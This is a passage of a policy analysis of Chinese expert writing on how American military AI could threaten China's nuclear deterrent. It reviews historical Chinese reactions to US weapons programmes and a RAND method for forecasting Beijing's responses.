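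Chen and Zhu also gave reasons for calm. They wrote that a country could keep its ability to retaliate by strengthening its silos, or by deceiving or attacking the enemy's sensors. They thought better reconnaissance could even help rivals who distrust each other, by giving leaders more credible information about what the other side was doing. But they acknowledged that the countermeasures could cause accidental escalation. For instance, the United States might take a Chinese attack on its surveillance satellites as the first move in a larger war, when China had meant only to hide its launchers.

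Chinese experts had worried about "non-nuclear strategic weapons" for years before the current interest in AI. Richter's survey for the Jamestown Foundation cites Zhang Yan, a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University, who wrote in 2018 that one such type, long-range conventional precision weapons, could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. An American AI programme therefore adds to an existing grievance, and it may be hard to tell how much of a Chinese complaint is about AI.

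### Faster American decisions

In the best-known claim in the Times review, the two Academy of Military Science researchers say AI could cut an American nuclear decision to 90 seconds or less. The claim is about how quickly Washington could decide, but some readers have taken it to mean how long everyone would have. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), in *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر*, describes it as a cut in the time available for decisions in nuclear crises. A faster American decision would not shorten an American missile's flight time, so it wouldn't by itself leave Beijing with 90 seconds to respond. It could help Washington exploit a brief opportunity, such as the minutes after a launcher leaves its tunnel. The figure is also unrelated to the 90 seconds that the Pentagon thinks China's warning system needs to detect a missile.

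Ding and Jiang give a similar but separate figure, citing a 2020 article in the American trade magazine *Aviation Week*. They write that a Carnegie Mellon University team, with support from the American armed forces, used space systems, existing networks and AI to shorten decisions from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They use this result in a passage on nuclear decisions, but nothing in their description of it concerns nuclear weapons, so it can't confirm the 90-second claim.

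Ding and Jiang worry at least as much about mistakes as about a deliberate attack. They expect commanders under extreme time pressure to hand over some of their judgement to software. Drawing on research into why people trust machines too much, they say that users stop checking a system's output and assume that an old system's safety checks have carried over to its replacement. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli program that proposed targets in Gaza, whose operators said they did little except approve its choices. If nuclear staff did the same, the software would largely determine the decision, even though a person would still formally make it.

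Some American experts share this concern. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI. But he expects AI to shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch. A promise to keep humans in control therefore only partly addresses the Chinese fear of an American mistake. It doesn't address the fear of a deliberate first strike, since a human could order one.

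### Cyberattacks on nuclear networks

AI could help an attacker search a nuclear network for weaknesses and rewrite malicious software so that defenders don't recognise it. Richter found this concern in several Chinese journals. Analysts from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology argued in October 2021 that such attacks could "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems so quickly that a country would feel pressure to use its weapons in a crisis. The victim would have little time to work out who was responsible, and even less under a policy of launch on warning.

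Some of the Chinese authors fear that terrorists or other third parties could use "smart intrusions" to set nuclear powers against each other. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese specialists jointly raised a similar possibility in September 2026. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

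A 2020 article by a Chinese analyst cites the Bush and Obama administrations' attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons programme by cyberattack as a sign of what China might face. This argument rests on past American behaviour, whereas writers on drone swarms have to argue mostly from what the technology might do.

The main Chinese counterargument is that AI also helps defenders, who can use it to look for flaws in their own networks and detect intruders. Some experts expect a continuing race in which each side finds weaknesses in the other's nuclear systems and repairs its own. Others have proposed practical steps, including backup networks and network layouts that are harder for outsiders to predict or map. Most of this writing dates from 2020 and 2021. AI has since become far better at finding software flaws, but that helps both attackers and defenders, so it does not settle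 the argument.

### Drone swarms

Chinese warnings about drone swarms, such as the July 2021 PLA Daily article, cover threats to more than missiles. The possible targets Richter lists include command networks and the early-warning systems Beijing would rely on to know when to retaliate.

Sceptics cite the strength of silos, the limited range of drones and China's geography. China may hide launchers in mountain caves or other remote places that drones would struggle to reach.

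These objections are strongest for silos and launchers deep inside China, and weaker for a large warning radar, which stands in the open and cannot move. The argument about range also depends on the drones starting from far away, but in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones close to Russian air bases and destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A swarm might therefore leave most of China's missiles intact but damage the sensors or communications that China needs in order to use them.

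The sceptical case also has fewer independent sources than it seems to. Richter takes these objections, and the main objection to submarine tracking, from a single 2020 article in Peking University's *Journal of International Studies*. This is probably Jia and Wang's article, which appeared in that journal that year and found that AI leaves nuclear stability intact. If so, an analyst who cited both Jia and Wang and the sceptics in Richter would count one article twice.

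### Tracking submarines

China has six operational Jin-class nuclear missile submarines and the United States has 14 Ohio-class ones, so China would lose a larger share of its sea-based force with each submarine an enemy found. A Chinese expert at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote in December 2024 that China's submarines are fewer and perform worse than those of other nuclear powers, and that researchers are therefore studying how AI might affect their survival.

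Chinese analysts describe how a navy could use cheap, uncrewed underwater vehicles against submarines. It would station large numbers of them in the narrow passages that submarines must use to reach their patrol areas. When a vehicle detected a submarine, AI would help the vehicle follow the submarine continuously or keep it out of certain waters. The analysts see this as both an opportunity for China's navy and a threat from the American one.

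The sceptics answer that no navy could deploy enough vehicles to search so much water. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why they and the analysts who worry about narrow passages could both be right. If each vehicle could detect a submarine within five kilometres, ten vehicles in a line could watch a strait 100 kilometres wide. Covering one million square kilometres of open sea would take more than 12,000, even if their search areas never overlapped. The danger to a Chinese submarine would therefore depend largely on whether it had to pass through a strait during a crisis or was already on patrol.

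### What Chinese writers want AI for

The radars and infrared satellites that China is building for launch on warning produce more data than commanders can absorb in a few minutes. Chinese experts hope that AI will screen the data and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time to think. Some also want AI to propose responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats.

The American armed forces guard against false alarms partly through dual phenomenology, a rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack before a retaliatory launch. For example, a satellite might detect the heat of a rocket engine, and a radar might then detect the missile. The rule works because the two systems rarely fail for the same reason. If each gave a false alarm on one night in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both would do so on the same night about once in a million nights.

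In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom think China probably lacks this safeguard. They cite several studies on combining data from multiple sensors into one automated judgement, written by PLA-affiliated researchers, including some linked to a missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang. Such a system can keep working if one sensor fails, and it may respond faster. But the combined judgement can hide where the evidence came from. A very strong false signal from a satellite might outweigh a radar that had detected nothing, and an officer who saw only the combined judgement might not notice that the sensors disagreed.

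Other evidence suggests that many Chinese specialists fear a missed attack more than a false alarm. Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese technical texts on AI in 2018 and found that the writers worried mainly about false negatives, meaning real attacks that a system fails to report. American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Richter and Tom note that an official at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

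Chinese writers discuss false alarms. A writer in the PLA Daily argued against automated retaliation in 2021, citing the false nuclear warnings of 1980 and 1983, and researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied why infrared satellites raise false alarms. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers kept their nuclear forces at higher readiness. Richter and Tom conclude that China is unlikely to automate retaliation and will probably look for technical solutions to false alarms rather than rules that slow its response. This is a reasonable reading of the journals, but the PLA would have good reason to keep its launch procedures out of them, and Richter and Tom say that outsiders cannot judge the matter with high confidence.

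Chinese researchers are also interested in AI for the missiles themselves. Some of the studies in the Times review consider how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past American defences. Saalman reports that the Air Force Early Warning Academy has worked on AI to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders. She suggests that several other Chinese systems, including the H-20 bomber, may use AI, but she infers this only from how useful it would be.

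Saalman's comparison with the United States suggests that both countries have applied AI more to the systems surrounding their nuclear weapons than to the weapons themselves. The US Air Force has announced plans to fit B-52 bombers with pods that carry AI-driven sensors, and the F-35 fighter programme office has chosen AI software to predict maintenance needs. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on America's Trident II submarine missile, and Chinese discussions of AI do not feature China's JL-2 and JL-3 submarine missiles. The United States publishes far more about such work than China does, so American analysts often have to guess about Chinese programmes.

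### The failures they fear

A shortage of training data is the most basic problem. No country has ever detected a large nuclear missile attack, so a warning model has to be trained on tests, simulations and false alarms. Ding and Jiang expect a model trained on so few examples to perform badly in unfamiliar situations, and perhaps to mistake a crisis for an attack. They also doubt that software could tell whether an enemy that struck a base that housed both nuclear and conventional missiles had meant to hit the nuclear ones.

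An enemy could also mislead the system deliberately. In Richter's account of the Chinese discussion, an adversary poisons data by working out how a model weighs information, then revealing or hiding things so that the model draws the wrong conclusion. For example, an army might leave decoy launchers in view until the software learns to treat them as real. Ding and Jiang also mention forged radar signals and jammed communications. In 2026, two Chinese military institutes published an analysis of a related danger, that AI could amplify false data.

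Deepfakes would deceive people rather than warning software. Chinese experts imagine someone fabricating a video or recording of a senior leader and leaking it to another country's intelligence service, whose analysts might believe that the leader had ordered an attack or was about to.

Chinese experts sometimes judge American and Chinese AI by different standards. Ding and Jiang argue that scarce data, deception and built-in hostility towards China could cause American systems to misjudge a crisis. The same article recommends that China use AI to improve its own warning and command systems, which they say would allow more time for decisions and reduce the risk of misjudgement. But Chinese systems would also lack data, and an enemy could deceive them in the same ways. American planners could easily make the opposite mistake by trusting their own software and fearing China's.

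### What Chinese officials have said

Official statements are much more general than the expert literature. In a position paper submitted to a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021, China called for prudent and responsible military use of AI. It said that "relevant weapon systems", which it did not specify, must remain under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time.

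The arms control white paper of November 2025 returned to this wording after the more specific 2024 statement with the United States. It added that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that human control should prevent unauthorised actions. Its official English version introduced the phrase "human primacy". The white paper also describes Chinese efforts to improve strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, the areas where many Chinese experts want to use AI.

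China could use AI in early warning without violating any of these formulas, just as the United States could without breaking its promise to keep a human "in the loop." Software that judges whether a missile is approaching is not a weapon system, and it does not make the final decision to launch.

China has been wary of multilateral rules that Western governments promote. It has endorsed neither of the two main documents from the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, including the 2024 *Blueprint for Action*, which emphasises human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China accepted that principle in its statement with the United States that year, so its objection may have more to do with the forum or the rest of the text than with the principle.

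Ding and Jiang doubt that either government could verify promises about military AI. Inspectors know how to examine missile launchers, nuclear material and test sites, but military AI consists largely of software, which a government could run in an ordinary data centre and change within weeks. Even with access to a model, inspectors might not be able to tell how it would behave in a crisis.

### Where the experts agree and disagree

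The most widely shared view among Chinese experts is that American AI could make it harder for China's nuclear forces to survive a first strike. Civilian scholars at Tsinghua expressed this view in 2018, and it recurs in both the CSET survey and the military research covered in the 2026 Times review. Because these experts draw on many of the same American sources, their agreement is better evidence that the belief is common in China than that the United States has the capability.

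Chinese experts also broadly support keeping the final nuclear decision in human hands, and many are interested in using AI before that decision, but they disagree about how far to trust it. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could reduce nuclear risk by making early warning more reliable and helping to verify arms control agreements. The analysts who fear poisoned data and deepfakes think the same warning systems could instead cause a disaster.

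Chinese experts disagree more openly about particular weapons. The arguments against drone swarms and underwater vehicles are about physical limits, such as the strength of a silo, the range of a drone and the size of an ocean. These limits would not protect a mobile launcher from software that helped existing satellites find it and existing missiles hit it. Chinese experts would therefore probably be more divided over a new American drone than over a new program for analysing satellite images, even if the drone attracted more attention.

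## How China reacted to earlier American military programmes

Chinese experts' writings show which American weapons they fear, but planners also need to know how China tends to respond. One guide is how it responded to earlier American programmes. Forecasters call the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases a base rate. To estimate one, a planner can find earlier programmes that resemble a new American system and count how often each kind of Chinese response followed. The planner can also record how long each response took, and then adjust for whatever is different this time.

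Four American programmes are useful precedents: missile defence after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, conventional prompt global strike, the THAAD deployment in South Korea, and the Third Offset Strategy. China clearly acted after each American move, but it is much harder to show that the move was the reason.

### Missile defence after 2002

The ABM Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The Pentagon then placed interceptors in Alaska and California, officially to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea.

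This worried Beijing because China had only about 20 intercontinental missiles in 2000. In a 2020 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Tong Zhao notes that the United States has 44 of these interceptors and appears to assume that it would fire four at each incoming missile, so it could engage 11. If an American first strike destroyed half of a force of about 20, the interceptors could, on paper, stop the rest.

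China responded to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by putting political pressure on Washington and its allies, working more closely with Russia on defence and campaigning for a ban on weapons in space. Its missile force grew slowly. Costlow (2021), in *The Missile Defense “Arms Race” Myth*, counts about 40 Chinese intercontinental missiles in 2010 and 98 in 2020, along with 48 on submarines. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) also treats two Chinese innovations as responses to the withdrawal: putting several warheads on one missile, and a weapon that enters orbit before it descends, which China tested twice in 2021. An orbital weapon can approach the United States from the south, while American warning radars mostly face north.

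Costlow accepts that the dates fit but doubts that missile defence was the cause, because in the same years the United States strengthened its conventional forces in the Pacific and Russia modernised its nuclear forces near the Chinese border. He adds that American intelligence was projecting substantial growth in China's arsenal two years before Bush's decision. This last point is weaker than it looks, because Washington was planning a national missile defence well before it left the treaty. In March 2000, Ferguson's *Sparking a Buildup* estimated how many extra warheads China might add in response. Chinese planners could have made the same calculation, so China may have begun reacting before the withdrawal.

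The evidence that American missile defences shaped China's arsenal is stronger for the types of weapon than for their number. The Pentagon's 2024 report, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), says that China is probably developing a long-range hypersonic glider and an orbital weapon partly because of "long-term concerns about United States missile defense capabilities". That explanation is more credible because the Pentagon has little reason to blame American defences for Chinese weapons. But the report also gives "qualitative parity" as a motive. The size of an arsenal evidently depends on much more than the other side's interceptors. Russia also faced the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, yet its long-range missiles fell from 1,104 in 2000 to 777 in 2005, according to Costlow.

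### Conventional prompt global strike

In the early 2000s the Pentagon began looking for a non-nuclear weapon that could hit a target anywhere in the world within an hour. One candidate was the boost-glide weapon, which is launched by a rocket and then glides through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. James Acton reported for the Carnegie Endowment (2014) that most of the money was by then going to a version with a range of roughly 5,000 miles, well short of the original goal.

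Chinese engineers paid close attention to American prompt-strike weapons. Saalman's *Prompt Global Strike* found that China's official defence white papers were becoming shorter, while its technical journals published a great deal of research on both countering such weapons and building them. China first tested a hypersonic glider in January 2014. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Hypersonic Missiles*, it tested the DF-17, a missile that can carry a glider, in 2017. It showed the missile at a parade in 2019.

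China may have copied the American programme, but it had other reasons to want gliders. Zhao's 2020 report quotes Chinese experts who thought the most important benefit of gliders was that they could get past missile defences. SIPRI surveyed Chinese texts on hypersonic weapons and found growing interest in Russia's programme as well. The DF-17 can reach American bases in the western Pacific but not the American mainland, so the PLA would probably have wanted it even if the Pentagon had never pursued prompt global strike.

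China may also react to American plans that no longer exist. In *Managing the Impact of Missile Defense on U.S.-China Strategic Stability*, Zhao describes Chinese experts who believed the United States was putting conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles. The Obama administration had considered this and dropped it, because a country under attack could not tell whether the incoming missiles were nuclear. Zhao warns that this mistaken belief could make China more determined to build its own long-range missile defences. Cancelling a programme may therefore do little to reassure Beijing unless Chinese experts hear about the cancellation and believe it.

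### THAAD in South Korea

Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is an American system that intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. In July 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy it in South Korea to defend against North Korean missiles. China's foreign ministry objected the same day.

Chinese experts were particularly worried about THAAD's radar. They calculated that it could watch Chinese intercontinental missiles release their warheads and decoys, then help the interceptors in Alaska tell them apart. Zhao's 2020 report says later research found a probable error in this calculation. A radar has to detect very small movements to distinguish warheads from decoys, and there is no evidence that THAAD's radar can.

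When the United States planned to deploy a THAAD missile-defence battery in South Korea, Beijing directed most of its pressure at the host country. In February 2017 the South Korean company Lotte agreed to give up a golf course for the site. Chinese authorities then closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, citing fire safety, and Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. In October the two governments agreed to repair relations, but the battery stayed.

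The evidence of causation is strongest here, although Beijing never formally acknowledged a boycott. The pressure fell on the company that had supplied the land, and it began to ease after the two governments settled the dispute. American officials may have made matters worse by threatening to expand the deployment to get China to impose more sanctions on North Korea. Zhao argues that Beijing saw this as an admission that the system threatened China.

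### The Third Offset and China's AI plan

The American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy in November 2014. It emphasised machine learning, autonomous weapons, and closer cooperation between people and machines. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and three months later Xi Jinping called for faster "intelligentization" of the PLA.

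Elsa Kania writes in a paper for the Hoover Institution that PLA academics followed the Third Offset from the start and that it intensified China's own military modernisation. She also describes other influences, including AlphaGo's victory at Go in March 2016, which the PLA's Joint Staff Department cited in a commentary on how AI could help commanders. Cai writes in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* that Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. That was five months before the White House published the AI papers that some analysts think China copied.

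The starting point is also debatable, because China was funding AI research in the late 1980s and the Third Offset was an American reaction to Chinese and Russian progress in sensors, networks and long-range weapons. The Third Offset probably influenced the PLA's turn towards AI more than it influenced the 2017 plan, which dealt largely with the civilian economy.

### Quick pressure and slow programmes

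| American move | What Beijing said | What it did | Delay | Evidence of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence after leaving the ABM Treaty, 2002 | Opposed it and campaigned against weapons in space | Built more long-range missiles, added multiple warheads and tested an orbital weapon | 8 to 19 years | Fair for weapon types, weak for numbers |
| Conventional prompt global strike, early 2000s | Little in white papers, much in technical journals | Tested gliders and deployed the DF-17 | More than 10 years | Mixed |
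| THAAD in South Korea, 2016 | Objected the same day | Restricted tourism and closed Lotte shops | About 8 months | Strong |
| Third Offset, 2014 | PLA authors studied it closely | Published a national AI plan and promoted military AI | Under 3 years | Fair for the PLA, weak for the national plan |

Beijing can object within hours and apply economic pressure within months. It applied such pressure openly only over THAAD, which was hosted by a smaller American partner that depended heavily on Chinese customers. China has since shown that it can also pressure the United States directly, for instance by restricting rare earth exports during a 2025 trade dispute. New weapons took much longer. Published plans, such as the one for AI, came sooner than weapons because ministries only had to write them.

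These cases suggest starting estimates of how China would respond to a new American AI system that helps find missile launchers. If Washington announces the system, an early Chinese protest is very likely. Economic pressure is more likely if an ally hosts the sensors than if the software runs in the United States. Visible changes to China's nuclear forces are unlikely in the first year, so their absence would be weak evidence that China had accepted the system.

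### Why China's nuclear force has grown since 2019

China has more than doubled its nuclear stockpile since 2019. This build-up is the largest and most disputed of its possible reactions to American programmes. If American weapons caused it, American restraint might slow it. Beijing has never officially explained the build-up, according to the CSIS podcast *China’s Expanding Nuclear Capabilities*. *Discerning the Drivers of China’s Nuclear Force Development* (Logan and Saunders, 2023), the study behind that discussion, compares six models of what China might want.

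The most familiar explanation is that China fears for its second-strike capability. American nuclear weapons have become more accurate and American sensors have improved. In 2019 Washington also left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned it from deploying medium-range missiles on land, including in Asia. China's new silos are a sensible answer to the threat of a first strike, because an attacker that assigned two warheads to each of the roughly 320 silos would need about 640 for the silos alone.

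Zhao accepts that the silos could help against a first strike, but his 2024 report argues that American weapons were not the main cause of the build-up. American capabilities had improved gradually, while China's build-up was sudden. China had not expanded its forces on this scale after Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles, in 1983, or after the ABM withdrawal. Silos are also an expensive answer to missile defence, because decoys and manoeuvring missiles could get past interceptors with far fewer launchers. Finally, Zhao points out that Beijing did not blame American weapons when foreign researchers found the silos, though it could have done so to put pressure on Washington.

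Zhao thinks the main cause was political. In his account, Xi expected the United States to become more hostile as China grew stronger, and believed a larger arsenal would make Washington treat China more cautiously. In December 2012, weeks after becoming Party leader, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word his predecessors had rarely used for it. In March 2021, as relations with the United States worsened, he told the PLA to "accelerate" its work on strategic deterrence, using a word that the Party's published plans had not included.

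These instructions show that Xi wanted a stronger force, but not why he wanted it. A leader who feared an American first strike might have given the same orders. Earlier leaders also valued nuclear weapons for the status they brought but kept the arsenal small, so status alone cannot explain the timing.

Zhang's December 2026 explanation accounts better for the earlier restraint. He argues that China has always based the size of its nuclear force on the country its leaders considered their main adversary. In the 1980s this was the Soviet Union. Once China could retaliate against Soviet cities, it stopped expanding its force and producing material for warheads, even though it could barely strike the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and their existing arsenal no longer seemed adequate. As late as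 2019, most Chinese warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

If Zhang is right, the muted reaction to Reagan's programme is weak evidence of how China would react to a similar one today. Zhao's own paper on missile defence says that good relations in the 1980s eased Chinese concerns. But Zhang's account does not easily explain why China roughly doubled its intercontinental missiles between 2000 and 2010, before the change of adversary. The account could also become circular, because any new missile would confirm it unless analysts had evidence, independent of the missiles, of whom China's leaders feared.

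Others think China wants coercive leverage. Zhao (2026) reports in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that American strategists tend to expect Beijing to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war, to make the United States back down. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that a stronger force gives China more options in a conflict over Taiwan. But it also finds that China still appears to follow its no-first-use policy, although its leaders would probably consider abandoning it if they faced an existential threat.

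Some American officials go further. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, who told a United Nations conference in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years. To match even the roughly 1,700 warheads the United States deploys, China would have to add more than 200 a year, about ten times as many as it added in 2025.

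The leverage explanation is hard to test because any country that can reliably retaliate can also make more credible threats. China might have built the force out of fear and still use it for coercion later.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* cautions that the changes outsiders can see do not clearly show what arsenal China wants or why. Three hundred new silos are consistent with all four explanations, so other evidence would be more useful for distinguishing between them.

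One test of China's purpose is whether the build-up stops. If China mainly wants to be sure it can retaliate, it should slow down once its leaders think enough missiles would survive an attack, as it did in the 1980s. If it wants parity with the United States, it should continue well beyond that point. If it is building the force for political effect, there is no obvious stopping point, because the right size depends on how Washington behaves.

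China's choice of weapons is also evidence of its motives. Decoys, mobile launchers and protected communications would fit a fear of American attack. Large numbers of low-yield regional weapons, along with exercises in using a few of them, would be better evidence of an interest in coercion. The DF-26 is weaker evidence of either motive, because China could use it to retaliate against an American base or to threaten one first.

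Zhao and those who emphasise survivability also make different predictions about what China will do if political relations improve while American sensors and interceptors keep getting better. If Zhao is right, China should slow its build-up, whereas a government worried about survivability should keep building. The 2026 agreement between Xi and Donald Trump may provide a partial test, if relations do improve. Planners should watch for new construction more than for missiles going into existing silos, because filling those silos may only complete earlier decisions.

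Internal Chinese documents would be the best evidence, especially a calculation of how many warheads had to survive an attack. In a 2020 report, Zhao found no detailed public Chinese study of what would count as an adequate response to missile defence. Without such a standard, a military service can justify almost any weapon it wants as a response to American interceptors. The dates of China's decisions could also help. Zhang and Zhao place the important ones in roughly the same years, but a document approving a much larger force before Xi took over in late 2012 would weaken the case for his personal role.

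The evidence so far suggests a mixture of motives. The change of adversary explains why the old force came to seem inadequate, and fear of a first strike explains the silos. Xi's political ambitions help to explain the speed and scale. The evidence for coercion as an original motive is weaker, because it rests mostly on what the weapons would allow China to do. American restraint might therefore slow the build-up, but planners have little basis for expecting restraint to end it.

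### Limits of the precedents

Four cases support only a very rough base rate. China used strong economic pressure in one of the four, or 25 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving two out of six, or 33 per cent. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for one in four runs from less than 1 per cent to about 81 per cent. Even that range assumes the cases are independent, which they are not, because China's gliders are a possible reaction to both missile defence and prompt global strike, and the dispute over THAAD was partly about missile defence.

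The list also leaves out American programmes that produced no visible reaction. Analysts remember THAAD because China punished South Korea, but Japan had accepted two radars of the same type, in 2006 and 2014, without a comparable boycott. Counting those deployments would lower the estimate of how often China responds with economic pressure. To calculate a proper rate, researchers would need to list all similar American programmes without first looking at how China reacted. If four out of twenty provoked a major response, the rate would be 20 per cent, but a study of only those four would suggest 100 per cent.

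It is just as hard to find out what China would have done without the American programme. Costlow points out that between 1972 and 1982 the United States built and then dismantled its only limited missile defence of the homeland, while the Soviet Union increased the warheads on its land-based intercontinental missiles from about 1,500 to almost 6,000. An arsenal can therefore grow quickly without new defences to overcome. The Soviet Union had other reasons to build, however, so this doesn't show that restraint is useless.

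Planners also have to decide which past cases resemble the new one, and their choice depends on why they think China reacts. Those who accept Zhang's argument should give little weight to anything before 2011, while those who accept Zhao's should look for periods when relations with Washington were equally bad, even if the weapons were different. A forecaster in 2015 who relied on China's restraint after 1983 and 2002 would have thought a large nuclear build-up unlikely, although Zhao and Zhang both date Xi's decision to begin one to around then.

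## Estimating the response to a new American AI initiative

A base rate gives a planner a starting estimate, which must then be adjusted for the features of the new system. *Anticipating Chinese Reactions to U.S. Posture Enhancements* (Gunness, Frederick et al., 2022) offers a detailed method for doing this. The RAND Corporation developed it for US Army Pacific, which wanted to anticipate Beijing's reactions to new American forces in Asia. The paper defines military posture as personnel, capabilities and agreements, which includes nuclear posture, but it does not directly address nuclear posture. Its worked examples are a set of surveillance sites in the Philippines, a fleet based in Australia and wider military access to India. Applying the method to AI and nuclear weapons therefore stretches it beyond the cases the paper examines.

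### Six factors in Chinese thinking

| Factor | What Beijing looks at | Support in RAND's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Military threat | Weapons that could reach Chinese territory, leaders, command networks or nuclear forces | Strong for hypersonic weapons, moderate for THAAD |
| Hostile intent | Alliances against China, worsening relations with Washington | Strong for the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia), moderate for US-India ties |
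| Regime legitimacy | Challenges over Taiwan, Xinjiang, Tibet or Hong Kong | Strong for Taiwan |
| Economic development | Threats to shipping lanes, energy supplies or markets | Moderate |
| Regional influence | Challenges to China's maritime claims or its standing with neighbours | Strong for the Philippines, moderate for Vietnam |
| US commitment to allies | Whether Washington would fight for them | Weak to moderate |

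American commitment to allies has the opposite effect from the other factors, because China is less likely to attack an ally that it believes the United States would fight for. The main evidence is the dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands, in which China eased its economic pressure after a clear American promise of defence but stayed aggressive in other ways.

Gunness and colleagues checked the factors against Chinese and Western literature and 14 cases from the past two decades. They rejected two other candidate factors, unrest inside China and Beijing's concern about its reputation for resolve. Because they preferred well-documented cases, their sample probably overrepresents dramatic reactions relative to quiet ones.

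### The features of an American move

The planner describes the American move by its location, the allies involved, its capabilities and its profile (its timing, visibility and accompanying rhetoric). Gunness and colleagues list 48 ways in which these features can affect the six factors. For example, a missile battery near Chinese bases increases the perceived military threat. Briefing Beijing in advance can make the move look less hostile, if Beijing believes the briefing. Recent history can magnify a concern, so a radar in a country that has just quarrelled with China will probably worry Beijing more than the same radar elsewhere.

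### The scale of responses

RAND sorts near-term responses into five levels. A response at one level can include steps from the levels below it.

| Level | Political | Economic | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None or minor | Routine protest | Warnings of economic damage | More intelligence collection |
| 2. Notable | Media campaign, cancelled meetings | Limits on tourism or some trade | Tests of new weapons |
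| 3. Elevated | Explicit threats, an end to cooperation | Boycotts, restricted supply chains | Targeted cyber operations, high-profile exercises |
| 4. Severe | Closing an embassy | Full trade cut-off | Direct use of force, large-scale cyber campaign |
| 5. Maximal | Declaration of war | Seizing foreign companies' assets | Major strikes, heightened nuclear alert |

Gunness and colleagues consider the level of China's response easier to predict than the particular step, and say China has not gone above level 3 in response to American, allied or partner activity since the Cold War. But they also describe a 2020 border clash in which Chinese troops killed at least 20 Indian soldiers, and suggest that India's growing security ties with the United States may have been a significant driver of China's behaviour. Direct force against an American partner belongs at level 4, so if the clash counts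 as a response to those ties, severe responses are rare but have occurred.

Longer-term responses can be political, such as courting a particular country; economic, such as moving supply chains; or military, such as new weapons, doctrine or organisation. RAND did not grade them by intensity because there is too little public information.

In these cases, China tended to combine political, economic and military steps when it was very worried, and usually took military steps alone when it was less worried. Its coastguard, maritime militia and cyber forces have made low-level military responses easier. Beijing also adjusts its public statements to its aims. After the clash with India, for instance, state media played down the fighting because officials wanted calm.

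### Applying the method

The planner specifies the American move, gathers the relevant history, checks each of the 48 links, combines them into an overall level of concern, and chooses plausible responses from the scale. For the surveillance sites in the Philippines, Gunness and colleagues arrived at level 3 and expected propaganda campaigns, limited economic retaliation and more Chinese patrols, but no substantial attack.

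Analysts combine the links by judgement, since the method has no weights or formula. One link, such as a threat to China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, may outweigh all the others. RAND intends the method for analysts who already know China well, and its main value is making them consider every link and write down their assumptions.

The final step is also hard to reconcile with the study's most important finding, that China's level of concern does not translate directly into aggressive behaviour. Beijing also considers what leverage it has and how far a dispute might escalate. Yet the planner assigns a level of concern and then looks up responses at that level and below. Estimating concern and response separately would be safer, especially since acute concern is more likely to change China's longer-term policies.

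American weapons that can target Chinese command and control, including the parts that affect nuclear forces or the regime's survival, carry "perhaps the highest risk" of a disproportionately aggressive response. *Managing Escalation While Competing Effectively in the Indo-Pacific* (Frederick, Gunness and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a broader set of military activities and found few clear Chinese red lines, mainly Taiwan and threats to command networks, nuclear forces or the regime.

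### Adapting the method to software

RAND's planners can make a missile battery less alarming to China by moving it further away or choosing a different host country. They don't have these options with software unless it depends on sensors in an allied country. For most AI systems, planners can change only the capabilities and profile.

Beijing will also find it hard to tell what a new American AI system can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so rivals may reach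 different conclusions about who is ahead. A planner should therefore record what the system does, what Washington says it does, and what Chinese analysts probably believe it does, and should base the forecast of Beijing's reaction on the analysts' beliefs.

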